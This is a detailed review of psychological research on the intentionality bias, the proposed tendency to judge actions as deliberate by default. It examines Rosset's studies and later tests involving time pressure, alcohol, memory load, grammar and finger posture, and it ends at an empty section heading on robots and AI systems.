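# The intentionality bias: judging actions as done on purpose by default

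## What the bias is and how Rosset tested it

The intentionality bias is a proposed tendency to judge actions as done on purpose unless something overrides that judgement. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset argued for it in *It's no accident* (2008), based on three experiments with adults. One of the sentences she gave people to read was "He set the house on fire". The man may have set the fire on purpose, or he may have forgotten a cigarette and the curtains caught. Most readers can see both possibilities if given a moment, but Rosset claims that they first take the fire as deliberate, and think of the forgotten cigarette only by setting that first reading aside.

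"Intentional" here means only "done on purpose." Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a different sense, for the way a belief or wish is about something.

To say that people see too much intent, one needs some idea of when they ordinarily see it. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe worked this out in 1997 by asking people, and Antonia Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, a doctoral thesis that tests Rosset's proposal, sets out their answer. People require five things before they call an act intentional. The man with the burning house must have had

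- a desire for the outcome (he wanted the house to burn),
- a belief about how to get it (he thought a match to the curtains would do it),
- an intention, meaning a decision to act,
- the skill to carry the act out,
- and awareness, while acting, that he was doing what he had decided to do.

In one study, Malle and Knobe told participants about a driver called Frank who bumps into a blue BMW. The versions differed in whether Frank hated or liked the car's owner, whether he knew whose car it was, and whether he noticed the bump. Judgements varied widely with these details. When desire, belief or skill was missing, people hardly ever called an act intentional.

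*Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of Malle and Knobe's first study, which asked whether people agree about which behaviours are intentional. Participants did agree, and giving them a definition made no detectable difference. This supports the idea that people share a concept of intentionality, but the replications did not retest the five conditions, which came from the later studies.

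An onlooker can't directly observe the mental conditions among the five. On the view that Malle and Knobe represent, people infer them from cues and background knowledge, and get better at this as they grow up. Rosset proposes instead that people start by judging an act to be on purpose, without evidence, and that children slowly learn to recognize accidents. The two accounts are less opposed than they look, since people could start from "on purpose" and apply Malle and Knobe's standard when they stop to think.

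Rosset's boldest wording of the claim, which appears in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, is that "we view *everything anyone ever does as intentional*". Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, a set of studies on belief in conspiracy theories, take her to include even things that nobody does deliberately, such as catching a cold. This is a much stronger claim than that people lean towards intent when they are in doubt, and evidence that they lean this way is not by itself evidence for it.

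Three related effects are easy to confuse with this one. The hostile attribution bias leads people to read malice into an ambiguous provocation, whereas Rosset's bias would apply equally to a harmless or kind act. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, define the side-effect effect as the tendency to judge bad foreseen side effects more intentional than good ones, so it depends on whether people see the outcome as morally good or bad. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, studied how adults explain natural things by what they are for, which doesn't require anyone to have acted.

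### The dual-process model

Rosset explains the bias with a dual-process model, in which a slow, effortful process can correct a fast, automatic one. Psychologists use such models to explain many sorts of judgement.

Whenever a person sees or reads about an action, the automatic process judges that it was done on purpose. The slower process can then check that judgment and either confirm it or override it with "by accident". If the slower process doesn't start or doesn't finish, the automatic judgment stands.

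Overriding the assumption of intent takes knowledge as well as time. In *Intentionality Bias*, her 2023 entry for ShortCogs, an online guide to cognitive biases, Rosset returns to the house fire and lists what a reader has to know to reinterpret it as an accident rather than arson: that people are fallible and forget burning cigarettes, that hardly anybody wants a house to burn down, and that curtains and wood catch fire easily. A reader who cannot apply this knowledge is left with the first interpretation. Eisenkoeck adds that the reader also has to notice any cues the situation offers and hold back the automatic answer.

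This account predicts that hampering the slower process should leave more "on purpose" judgements standing for actions that usually happen by accident, such as breaking a vase, because the two processes give different answers about them. It should change little for actions that people usually perform deliberately, since both processes then give the same answer. Hurry can hamper the slower process, and ShortCogs also lists multitasking, alcohol, and being young and knowing less about the world. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, state the prediction more generally: people whose mental capacity is short should judge more behaviour to be intentional. Their two experiments found no such effect.

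The model, at least as Eisenkoeck lays it out, includes no figure for how long an override takes, which matters for the first experiment.

### Study 1: judging sentences in a hurry

Rosset wrote 34 test sentences describing actions that a person could do on purpose or by accident. Of these, 22 describe typically accidental actions ("She broke the vase"), and her argument relies mainly on these 22. The other 12 describe typically deliberate actions ("He ripped the piece of paper"). She added 40 control sentences, half plainly deliberate ("She baked a cake") and half plainly accidental ("He sneezed from allergies").

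Participants marked each sentence as something generally done "on purpose" or "by accident". Half of them had 2.4 seconds per sentence and the rest had 5. Each person's intentionality score is the percentage of sentences of a given kind that he or she marked "on purpose". Eisenkoeck reprints the group averages:

| Kind of sentence | 2.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Typically accidental | 22% | 15% |
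| Typically intentional | 66% | 69% |
| Control, plainly deliberate | 98% | 98% |
| Control, plainly accidental | 2% (probably 5%) | 5% (probably 2%) |

The two numbers in the last row have most likely been swapped. Eisenkoeck's table has the hurried group at 2% and the unhurried group at 5%, but the text of the thesis states more than once that the hurried group scored higher on these sentences.

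The main result is in the top row. Hurried readers called significantly more of the typically accidental actions deliberate (p < .001). There was no significant difference for the typically intentional sentences, which is also what the model predicts. Later replication attempts had mixed results. Eisenkoeck found the increase again, but Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) and Elmore in *Are People More Likely to See Actions as Intentional* (2025) did not.

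Even if the figures are sound, the rise is seven percentage points, or about one and a half sentences out of 22, and hurried readers still answered "by accident" 78% of the time. If people's first answer is always "on purpose", then on most of these sentences they reached that answer, doubted it and replaced it within 2.4 seconds, while also reading the sentence. This is possible, and since the model sets no minimum time for an override, the 78% does not refute the model. But Study 1 did not observe anyone before the default had been corrected. It measured a shift, and Rosset inferred the default from it. A more direct test would use more than Study 1's two time limits, shortening the limit step by step to look for a point at which most answers to the typically accidental sentences become "on purpose".

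Guessing could also explain these results. If hurried readers guessed on one sentence in five, with their guesses split evenly, the score for typically accidental sentences would rise from 15% to 22%, as it did, and the score for typically intentional ones would fall from 69% to about 65%, close to the 66% Rosset found. The plainly deliberate controls are evidence against this, because guessing at that rate would have lowered their score from 98% to 88%, and it did not change. But people probably guess more when they are unsure about a sentence, and for those sentences the averages fit guessing about as well as they fit a default.

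The procedure raises other worries. Rosset asked whether an action is *generally* done on purpose, so participants could answer from a sense of how vases usually get broken, without judging the woman in the sentence. Eisenkoeck notes that hurry, besides cutting thinking short, may make people anxious, and that an anxious reader might see a harmful act as more of a threat and so as more deliberate. Rosset also ran the task with pen and paper, and some of her participants may have written answers after their time was up. When Eisenkoeck moved the task to a computer, many participants, especially in the hurried group, missed so many answers that their data had to be excluded, yet Rosset reported no such losses. If some of her participants did answer late, the true effect of hurry could be larger than seven points, since late answers would make the two groups more alike.

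### Study 2: describing what comes to mind

Seeing "by accident" printed on a form reminds people that accidents happen, so Rosset removed this reminder in her second study. Participants read the ambiguous sentences and described what they pictured in their own words. After finishing all the descriptions, they went back and said whether each event was on purpose or by accident.

That last step was necessary because descriptions can be hard to classify. Brotherton and French, who borrowed the method, repeat one of Rosset's examples. In response to "He dripped paint on the canvas", somebody described a man in overalls with a brush, looking down at a large canvas on the floor of a loft. He might be an artist dripping paint on purpose or a decorator who spilled it by accident. Some answers remain unclear even when participants are asked. One of Brotherton and French's participants pictured a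 man laughing outside a burning building with a petrol can in his hand, but marked the fire as accidental. They excluded 24 such answers out of 1,224.

Rosset found that people gave significantly more intentional interpretations under these conditions, even for typically accidental actions such as breaking the vase. This is in some ways better evidence than Study 1, because participants were not given the alternatives. It suggests that deliberate versions of an event come to mind readily, but it cannot show that they come to mind first, because participants wrote at their own pace and reported only the interpretation they settled on. The result could also reflect how people use language rather than how they think. Rosset pointed out that English speakers often mark an accident by their wording, so "She broke the vase", without such wording, may already suggest purpose.

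The results also depend on the choice of sentences. According to Brotherton and French, Rosset's pretesting showed that people almost never read "She burnt the meal" as intentional and almost always read "She averted her eyes" that way. Only 12 of the 34 sentences, including the house fire and "She kicked the dog", fell in the middle, with between 27% and 69% of people reading them as intentional. When Brotherton and French gave just those 12 to psychology students, the 86 whose answers they kept read an average of 7.5 as intentional. That is significantly more than half, but an unbiased reader would not necessarily score half. Replacing a few of the 12 with sentences like "She burnt the meal" would lower the figure for the same people. An overall percentage therefore can't establish a default unless we know independently how many of the actions an unbiased reader would call deliberate.

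### Study 3: a surprise memory test

The third study tested whether people who judge an act accidental first take it as deliberate and then override that judgment. People tend to remember material better when they have processed it more thoroughly, so if this override occurs, the extra processing should make acts judged accidental easier to remember.

Participants judged 12 sentences, each describing a clearly intentional or clearly unintentional action. One group sorted them as intentional or unintentional. The control group sorted them as pleasant or unpleasant, which Rosset assumed people can do without overcoming an automatic first answer. Both groups then took a surprise recall test, and the group that had judged intent remembered more of the unintentional sentences than the control group did.

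Both groups read the same sentences, so the result cannot simply mean that sneezes and stumbles are more memorable than cakes. Something about judging intent made people remember the accidental items better. Rosset thinks they first judged these actions as done on purpose and then reversed that judgment. Of her three studies, this one comes closest to testing that mechanism, because it uses actions that hardly anybody would end up calling deliberate. But a better memory score shows only that people did more mental work on a sentence, and that work may not have been a reversal. Someone deciding whether a stumble was intentional may wonder what caused it, perhaps a loose paving stone, which they would have no reason to do when sorting it as unpleasant. That thought alone would help them remember the sentence.

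## Does less time or attention make people see more intent?

Psychologists have tested Rosset's model by trying to make it harder for people to override the default judgment of intent, using deadlines, alcohol and memory tasks. They have also studied people whose ability to override it should be weak.

### Time pressure

In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow did not find Rosset's effect of hurry, but by Eisenkoeck's account their results were mixed. Hurry made no significant difference to the score for typically accidental sentences, but it did raise the score when they pooled these with the typically intentional ones, as well as the score for the plainly accidental controls. Eisenkoeck suggests that they missed Rosset's effect because they tested fewer people and analysed the data differently.

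Their second finding is harder for Rosset to explain. Participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. Rosset's model would lead us to expect slower responses to unintentional actions, because judging that something happened by accident is supposed to take an extra step. The finding doesn't refute the model, since the sentences also differ in other ways that affect speed. For example, "He sneezed from allergies" nearly states the answer.

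In her own, larger replication, Eisenkoeck ran the task online with Rosset's two time limits and half as many control sentences, and kept 294 of the 340 people who started. The hurried group called 32.3% of the typically accidental actions deliberate, compared with 26.8% for the unhurried group (p = .004, one-tailed). The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and close to the seven points Rosset found.

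The other sentences make this result less clear, since here too the hurried people may simply have guessed more. If people guess on some share of the sentences, and their guesses split evenly between the two answers, their score moves towards 50% by that share of its distance from 50%. The last column below is this report's calculation from Eisenkoeck's averages, and shows how much extra guessing would account for each change by itself.

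| Kind of sentence | 5 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Extra guessing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically accidental | 26.8% | 32.3% | 24% |
| Typically intentional | 73.0% | 68.4% | 20% |
| Control, plainly deliberate | 96.0% | 91.0% | 11% |
| Control, plainly accidental | 5.5% | 11.9% | 14% |

All four scores moved towards 50%. If people guessed on a fifth to a quarter of the ambiguous sentences and roughly one in eight of the plain ones, they would produce this table even without a default. A default alone can't explain it, because if hurry only left more "on purpose" judgements uncorrected, it couldn't lower any score. But the score for plainly deliberate actions fell significantly, and the fall for typically intentional ones just missed significance (p = .055).

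Eisenkoeck suspected that some participants had not been paying attention, so she reran the analysis without those who had made more than one mistake on a set of control sentences. The typically accidental score still rose under time pressure, from 23.1% to 28.2%. Guessing could explain that rise only if hurried people guessed on an extra 19% of sentences, but this should also have lowered the typically intentional score from 73.8% to about 69%, and that score was 74.3%.

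The override account fits these figures better. If hurry prevented about one override in fifteen, the typically accidental score would rise by the five points observed and the typically intentional score by less than two. This is probably the best evidence for Rosset in any of the timed experiments, but it is still not strong. The margin of error on the typically intentional comparison is five to six points either way, so a fall of four and a half points is just about compatible with the data.

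The screening also left two groups that may no longer be comparable. It kept 131 of the 165 unhurried participants but only 76 of the 129 hurried ones. Those 76 had answered accurately under time pressure, which many of the 131 might not have been able to do. Eisenkoeck had already raised a similar worry about dropping people who missed too many answers, because those who remained could be unusually efficient readers or people who tend to jump to conclusions. People who jump to conclusions might have scored high with any time limit.

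### Alcohol

Alcohol most impairs effortful thinking, such as holding back a response or attending to several cues at once, so drunk people should override the assumption of intent less often. *There Is No Such Thing as an Accident* (Bègue, Bushman and colleagues, 2010), which Rosset co-wrote, tested this on 92 French men who thought they had come to a food tasting. Half of the men got a fruit cocktail with enough alcohol to bring their blood alcohol to about 0.10%, and the rest got one without alcohol. Within each group, the researchers told half the men that the drink was alcoholic and half that it was not, to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of expecting it. About half an hour later, the men judged 50 sentences, 20 of them ambiguous.

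Among the 80 men in the analysis, those who had drunk alcohol called 43% of the ambiguous actions intentional, compared with 36% for those who had not. Guessing is a poor explanation for the difference this time. To produce it, the drunk men would have had to guess on half of the ambiguous sentences, beyond any the sober men guessed on, but the participants as a whole got 98% or 99% of the control sentences right.

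The statistics are weaker than they look, though. Bègue and colleagues give the difference as p < .05, but the test result they report, F(1, 76) = 3.75, works out at about p = .056. The breakdown by group is also odd:

| | Expected alcohol | Expected no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 40% | 45% |
| Drank no alcohol | 40% | 32% |

Alcohol affected judgments of intent only among men who believed they were drinking fruit juice. If alcohol simply stops people from overriding a default judgment of intent, it should do so whatever they believe they are drinking. Perhaps men who thought they were drunk took more care over their answers. The pattern may also be due to chance, since the interaction between drinking alcohol and expecting it was not significant (p = .07).

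Even if the effect were solid, it would be unclear how alcohol produced it. Eisenkoeck and colleagues object that alcohol affects many mental functions at once. Most of the ambiguous sentences also described something going wrong, as Bègue and colleagues note, so alcohol may have made the men more suspicious of other people without making them worse at correcting a first judgement.

### Judging a finger on film

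The wording of Rosset's sentences may itself suggest purpose. Moore and Pope (2014), in *The intentionality bias and schizotypy*, avoided this problem by using video clips. Each clip in their finger-video task shows a hand with one finger strapped to a key. After a moment, the finger moves down and presses the key. Moore and Pope told 35 participants that in some clips the person pressed the key, while in others a pulley under the keyboard pulled the finger down. After each clip, participants said whether the movement was intentional.

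All 24 clips in fact showed the same movement, made by the pulley, and differed only in how long the finger stayed still beforehand. Participants still answered "intentional" 64.2% of the time, significantly more than 50%. Moore and Pope took this as support for an automatic default.

That conclusion assumes that an unbiased viewer would score 50%, and there is not much reason to think so. Participants knew that the clips were a mixture, but nobody had told them it was an even one. In ordinary life, a finger on a key nearly always moves because its owner moves it. A viewer who couldn't tell the clips apart could sensibly rely on that experience and score above 50% without any automatic judgement. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) also found that the answer depends on the finger's posture. And because every clip showed the same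 movement, someone who judged only by what they saw and answered consistently would have scored either 0 or 100%. Scores in between suggest that many participants varied their answers because they expected to see both kinds of clip.

Eisenkoeck stresses that the pulley really moved the finger, so every "intentional" answer was a mistake, and she argues that only mistakes in this direction can be evidence of a bias. But the mistakes alone don't show how people came to make them. Moore and Pope, for example, offer an evolutionary explanation. Failing to notice a deliberate act may be more harmful than imagining one, because the person behind it could be a threat. An observer who weighed the two errors this way would lean towards "intentional" whenever in doubt, even with unlimited time to think. This bias wouldn't require the two processes in Rosset's model.

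Eisenkoeck also ends up putting little weight on the overall level of the score. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether the score changes with the conditions.

### Remembering digits

Eisenkoeck and colleagues varied working-memory load because it is more specific than hurry or alcohol, and because many theorists treat reliance on working memory as a defining feature of slow, effortful thinking. Participants saw one digit, six digits or none, then watched the finger clip, said whether the movement was intentional, and said whether a given digit had been in the set. If overriding the default judgment of intent needs working memory, people holding six digits in mind should have answered "intentional" most often.

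| Digits to remember | Laboratory (42 people) | Online (323 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| One | 64.9% | 60.7% |
| Six | 61.9% | 63.4% |

Neither experiment found a significant effect. The laboratory experiment had only 14 people in each group, a number the researchers chose because a pilot study had shown a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Its six-digit group also got an average of only 14.7 of the 24 memory questions right, when guessing would have got 12. Some of these participants may have given up on the digits, which would have freed their attention for the finger.

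The online experiment is more informative, but it doesn't clearly rule out an effect. Its averages rose with the number of digits people had to remember, as Rosset would predict. The average was 4.3 points higher with six digits than with none, with a rough 95% interval of about −1 to +9, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The five-point rise that Eisenkoeck found under time pressure is well within that range. The memory load may also have been light, since people remembering six digits answered almost as many memory questions correctly as people remembering one (21.4 versus 22.0).

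A defender of the model could also reply that repeating digits to oneself is not a social task, so it might not interfere with whatever people use to think about intentions. The procedure, as the researchers describe it, set no deadline for the judgement, so someone with a busy memory might still complete the override, a little later than usual. Both replies are reasonable, but each makes the model harder to test. In Rosset's account, the override takes effort, and if it survives a demanding second task, it is unclear what sort of effort it takes.

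Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, studied judgments of intent with and without a deadline. Their task differed from Rosset's. Participants rated how intentional a foreseen side effect was, on a scale from 0 to 7, while remembering a pattern of dots. In one story a farmer's pesticide harms a neighbour's crop, and in its counterpart the farmer's antifungal treatment protects it. In the first study, with 195 people and no deadline, those who had dots to remember took about nine seconds to answer, compared with five for the others. The extra time could have hidden an effect of load, so the second study, with 233 people, gave the groups with dots only six seconds to read the end of the story and respond.

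In both studies, load made people see *less* intent in good side effects. In the second, the average rating fell from 2.8 without load to 1.9 with a difficult dot pattern and 1.7 with an easy one. Ratings of bad side effects did not change significantly. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that these were already too high to rise much. The stories spell out what the character knew and wanted, so readers have less to infer than they do from "She broke the vase", and Rosset could say that her model was never meant to cover such cases. Still, the results count against the general prediction that people with less spare mental capacity will judge more behaviour to be intentional. Under load, these participants seem to have judged intent by whether the outcome was good or bad.

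### People with a weaker override

Another approach is to compare people without changing the task. Moore and Pope also measured schizotypy, meaning unusual beliefs and perceptions that resemble symptoms of schizophrenia but occur in healthy people. Participants higher in schizotypy answered "intentional" more often. The correlation was .53 with a questionnaire on odd perceptions and .45 with one on delusion-like beliefs. Moore and Pope think this may be because people high in schizotypy have weaker control over their automatic responses. In a French study described by Eisenkoeck, Peyroux and colleagues (2014) found that patients with schizophrenia called more actions intentional than healthy people did, even though the sentences were unambiguous. This tendency was associated with poor impulse control.

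Later work on healthy people gives this explanation less support. *The intentionality bias in schizotypy* reports the association again, mainly for social situations. If a weak override were responsible, how efficiently people could inhibit a response should have predicted how much intent they saw, but it did not. In a preregistered analysis, Tidoni and colleagues found no correlation (r = −.04) between scores on the perception questionnaire and the overall rate of "intentional" answers.

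Age should provide an easier test. In 2014, Rosset and Rottman suggested that children might grow out of seeing intent in nearly everything as they learn about other causes of behaviour, such as reflexes, get better at spotting the signs of an accident, and become more able to hold back an automatic answer.

Their best example is a 1978 study by Smith, which Eisenkoeck summarizes. Four-year-olds watched films of actions and judged them all intentional, including one in which an umbrella hooked somebody's arm. Five-year-olds on average said this only of voluntary movements. Six-year-olds, like adults, also required that the person had meant to cause the result. Rosset and Rottman would expect this pattern, but the results would look much the same if four-year-olds had not yet learned what "on purpose" means.

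If people keep getting better at overriding the bias into their twenties, as their frontal lobes mature, teenagers should show a stronger bias than adults. Eisenkoeck tested this at the Science Museum in London, where visitors judged Rosset's sentences on a phone or tablet. She excluded most of the 1,083 participants, largely because the museum was noisy and she wanted only people who had made no mistakes on the control sentences. Among the remaining 312, aged 12 to 67, age explained less than 0.1% of the variation in scores for typically accidental sentences.

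These people had no time limit and judged everyday actions like stepping in a puddle, so even 12-year-olds may have been able to override the bias well enough. Eisenkoeck acknowledges this, and she also tested schoolchildren from the age of eight and measured their IQ. Neither age nor IQ predicted how much intent they saw. This is some evidence against the idea that recognizing an accident takes knowledge and mental effort, but the change Smith observed happened between the ages of four and six, and both of Eisenkoeck's samples were older.

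## Which features make an action look intended

If people first take every action to be deliberate, that first judgement should be the same however the action looks or is described. Details could still change the final answer, because in Rosset's model people use them in a slower process to decide whether to override the first judgement. So a study that shows only that details matter doesn't count against her model. A better test is whether some details push even quick judgements towards "by accident".

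### Grammar

In a sentence like "She broke the vase", the person whose intent is in question is the grammatical subject. Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Syntax and intentionality*, tested what happens when that person is the object instead. In their first experiment, participants judged whether subjects or objects had acted on purpose when their intent was unclear. Some participants had to answer quickly, while others could take their time. Hurried participants saw more intent in subjects than unhurried ones did, which matches Rosset's result, but less intent in objects.

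If people saw intent by default in everyone the sentence mentioned, the scores for grammatical subjects and objects would both have risen. Guessing doesn't explain this pattern well either, because it could produce it only if people without time pressure saw intent in fewer than half of the subjects and more than half of the objects.

The second experiment used sentences such as "John exchanged products with Susan". An exchange normally takes two willing people, so the event gives little reason to think John acted more deliberately than Susan. Participants nevertheless tended to see more intent in whoever was the subject of the sentence. In the third experiment, Strickland and colleagues encouraged people to think about the events that such sentences usually describe, and the tendency became significantly weaker. They concluded that people judge intent both through an automatic link between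 being the subject and acting on purpose, and through slower thought about the event.

This account still has a fast process and a slow one, but the fast one responds to a person's place in the sentence. It could explain why hurry raises the intentionality score for "She broke the vase" without assuming that people see actions in general as intended by default. A defender of the default could fairly reply that it applies to whoever performs the action, whereas the object of a sentence usually has something done to them. That reply works less well for Susan, who is trading as much as John is. Even so, people could first judge that both acted on purpose, then revise that judgment more for Susan on reflection.

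An earlier finding about grammar failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution. In 2011, William Hart and Dolores Albarracín had people read about a man who shot another after a gambling disagreement. Some read that he "was firing gun shots" and others that he "fired gun shots". Those who read "was firing" judged him to have acted more intentionally, by 0.67 to 0.77 standard deviations, and imagined the shooting in more detail. Anita Eerland and colleagues organized 12 new studies, published as a *Registered Replication Report* (2016). The difference in judged intent was between 0 and −0.24 standard deviations, so if anything, "was firing" made the shooting seem less intentional. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Report Looks at Verbal Aspect Effects on Perceived Intent*, the result surprised all 12 teams.

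The wording did affect how readers pictured the event. Zwaan (2016), who co-led the replication, describes related experiments in which his group also asked how many times one man hit another. People who read "was hitting" consistently estimated more blows than people who read "hit", but the wording had only weak and inconsistent effects on their judgements of intent.

The new studies changed one phrase in the original story, with Hart and Albarracín's agreement. That probably doesn't explain the failure to replicate, since Zwaan reports that another study, using the original text, also found no effect (average ratings were 3.79 for "was firing" and 3.86 for "fired"). Hart suggested in *A Comment on Eerland et al. (2016)* that the effect might depend on who takes part. That is possible, but a dozen samples showed no sign of the effect, so anyone defending this explanation would need to specify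 which people it applies to.

This does not refute Strickland and colleagues, because the form of a verb is different from a person's role in the sentence. It does show that a large effect of wording on perceived intent can disappear when other laboratories look for it. The finding that people see more intent in the subject of a sentence when hurried has some independent support, since Eisenkoeck found it again with Rosset's sentences. The finding that they see less intent in the object is new and more damaging, and it still needs independent replication.

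### Level of description

The same behaviour can be described in several ways. For example, a man can move a pen, write a cheque and help some children, all at once. In *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, Andrew Monroe, Glenn Reeder and Lauren James tested whether people judge intent differently depending on which description they are given.

In the first study, 56 students read about a businessman worth about $100 million who had given nothing to charity for years. He phones his accountant, meets officials from a school system that serves mainly poor children, and hands over a cheque for $10 million. In one version, he does this after a quiet night. In the other, a group has broken into his home, tied him up and threatened to kill him within a week unless he makes the donation.

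Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how intentionally he had done each of six things. Three were concrete: calling the accountant, meeting the officials and writing the cheque. The others were more abstract: helping the children, giving money to a charitable cause and doing a good deed.

| Description | No threat | Death threat | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete acts | 6.18 | 4.76 | 1.42 |
| Abstract acts | 5.68 | 2.44 | 3.24 |

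The threat made much more difference to the abstract acts. Most of that difference was associated with what participants thought the man wanted. Participants who thought he wanted to save his life didn't say he had intentionally helped the children, although the children got the money either way.

Monroe and colleagues found a similar pattern with a hostile act. Ninety-six students watched a video of a hand-slapping game in which Harry hits Tom surprisingly hard. Half had read that Tom had earlier refused to help Harry study for an exam, and the other half had read that Tom had helped. Ratings of "intentionally hurt Tom" and a similar item were higher after a refusal (4.31) than after help (3.24). Ratings of the slap itself were nearly the same, at 6.18 after a refusal and 6.26 after help.

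They also tested more mundane explanations. Abstract outcomes usually come later than concrete acts, which leaves more time for something else to intervene. In a third study, 297 people therefore read about a man whose uncle dies after taking heart pills the man gave him, either at once or after emergency surgery and a shortage of blood. The extra steps made no difference. The man's motive strongly affected whether people thought he had intentionally "killed" his uncle, but hardly affected whether they thought he had intentionally picked up the pills. The pattern also held when the outcome was morally neutral (a widget changes colour) and when people were asked whether he had acted accidentally.

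Monroe and colleagues see this as a compromise. In their view, people call concrete acts intentional almost regardless of context, which fits the intentionality bias, but judge abstract acts by their motives.

The second half of the compromise is well supported, but the first half attributes too much to the bias. It is hard to write a cheque by accident, and Malle and Knobe's five conditions already predict these results without requiring a default. The threatened businessman wants to hand over the money to save his life and knows what he is doing, so he writes the cheque intentionally. He may have no desire to help the children, in which case he does not help them intentionally. "Almost regardless of context" also overstates the result in his case, since the threat lowered ratings for the concrete acts by a significant 1.4 points. Some participants may have taken "intentionally" to mean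 "of his own free will".

A good test of a default would use concrete acts that usually happen by accident, such as breaking a vase, and Monroe and colleagues accept that context might matter more for those. Their participants also had unlimited time, so the ratings reflect final judgements and give little evidence about initial ones. Monroe and colleagues predict that hurried or distracted people will rate concrete acts as before, but will judge abstract ones less by motives and more by wording and familiar patterns of events. This prediction differs from Rosset's, and the lower ratings that Zucchelli and colleagues found for good side effects under memory load, described above, fit it somewhat better than they fit a default.

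### Posture

Tidoni and colleagues reused the finger-video task, in which viewers judge whether a person pressed a button or a device pulled the finger down, but with clips showing two people and two finger postures. In some clips the finger was bent, as it usually is when somebody presses a button, and in others it was straight. An experimenter moved the button by hand while the person being filmed moved along with it, and no tendon or muscle visibly tightened. The 41 participants in the analysis believed that the device was real and that the clips were a mixture of presses and pulls.

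| | Bent finger | Straight finger |
|---|---|---|
| Judged intentional, first half of the task | 72% | 25% |
| Judged intentional, second half | 63% | 29% |
| Average time to answer "intentional" | 0.62 s | 0.72 s |
| Average time to answer "unintentional" | 0.70 s | 0.59 s |

Combined, the percentages come to about 47%, so these viewers did not lean towards intent. Moore and Pope's 64% may therefore be due in large part to the particular finger in their clip.

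The response times challenge the override account more directly. If people have to override a default to answer "unintentional", that answer should be slower for both postures. It was slower for the bent finger but about an eighth of a second faster for the straight one. A helpful cue might speed up the override, but the override would still take some time, so "unintentional" should still be the slower answer. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow's participants were also faster with unintentional actions, but the sentences they judged differed in many ways, whereas here viewers gave both answers to the same straight finger.

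The crossover is limited as evidence because the faster answer was also the more common one in each case. People tend to answer quickly when they are confident and slowly when they go against their first impression. The response times may show only that a bent finger looked deliberate and a straight one didn't, which the percentages already showed. Tidoni and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and they doubt that response times are a good measure of whether people attribute intent automatically.

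A defender of Rosset could also point to the experiment's timing. The finger was visible at rest for 0.1 to 2.5 seconds, then moved for around 0.3 seconds. Viewers could not answer until about 0.37 seconds after it stopped, and the clock started only then. A viewer could easily have thought "on purpose", noticed the straight finger and changed the answer before the clock started. In that case the recorded times would measure how sure people were of a judgement they had already made, and an initial default could have gone unrecorded.

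Moving a finger strapped to a machine isn't an ordinary action, either. The experimenters had shown participants a prototype of the device and told them that it sometimes pulled the finger. Rosset removed this kind of reminder from her second study. People who expect half-hidden machinery to move someone's finger may suspend the assumption of intent that they make everywhere else. Tidoni and colleagues more or less grant this when they note that we hardly ever meet people moved by strings, and so are not surprised when a human body moves itself.

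Some viewers certainly had a theory about posture, because they mentioned it when asked afterwards how they had decided. They judged the bent finger intentional 74% of the time and the straight one 22%. Among viewers who did not mention posture, the figures were closer, at 61% and 32%. These viewers may have used the cue without noticing, or may just not have thought to report it.

The near-zero overall correlation with schizotypy concealed two opposite correlations, one for each posture. People who reported more unusual perceptions saw less intent in the bent finger (r = −.45) and more in the straight one (r = .43). If they had trouble overriding a default, as Moore and Pope proposed, they should have seen more intent in both. Tidoni and colleagues suggest that these people are less flexible in relating a posture to the goal of the action. Inattention would produce the same pattern, since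 it too would pull both scores towards the middle. Both explanations are tentative because the analysis included only 40 people, but a weak override fits the results worse than either.

### Matching cues instead of overriding a default

Tidoni and colleagues propose that people compare what they see with what a deliberate act of that kind usually looks like. For example, observers who know that the goal is to press a button also know roughly how a hand does that. The movement looks intended if its posture and timing fit that expectation, and unintended if they don't. On this account, neither judgment is the default. The same process could produce mistakes in both directions. If a machine moved someone's finger in the usual way, the press would look deliberate, while an intended movement by someone wearing a clumsy exoskeleton might look unintended.

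The posture results support the account, but the evidence for timing as a cue is thin. The researchers expected a longer wait before the movement to make it look more intentional, since the person would seem to have had more time to decide. The length of the wait had no overall effect. With the bent finger, a wait of about 1.6 seconds led to fewer "intentional" answers than a wait of 0.4 seconds (60% against 72%), but the trend was not steady.

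Monroe and colleagues cite work by Amanda Woodward as showing that children as young as six months can tell purposeful movements from others. Children that young can hardly have the knowledge of human fallibility supposedly needed to override a default judgment of intent. But they could tell the movements apart without judging any of them to be accidents, so the default could still develop later.

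Among Eisenkoeck's attentive participants, hurry raised the typically accidental score but not the typically intentional one. A default explains this directly, while cue matching needs an added assumption, for instance that hurried readers fall back on the cue that is quickest to read. Strickland and colleagues' work suggests that this cue might be who the subject of the sentence is.

The accounts predict different results if viewers had to judge Tidoni's clips under shorter and shorter deadlines, timed from when the finger starts to move. If people see actions as intentional by default, the straight finger's intentionality score should rise until it matches the bent finger's, which should hardly fall. If people match cues, the gap should remain as long as they have time to make out the posture. With even shorter deadlines, both scores should move towards whatever people guess when they have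 seen nothing.

A sentence such as "John collided with Susan" would allow a similar test, because either person might have acted on purpose. If people judge actions as intended by default, hurrying them should make both John and Susan seem more deliberate. If their quick judgments instead depend on who is the grammatical subject, hurrying them should make John seem more deliberate and Susan less so, and changing the sentence to "Susan collided with John" should reverse the effect.

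## Judging intent in robots and AI systems

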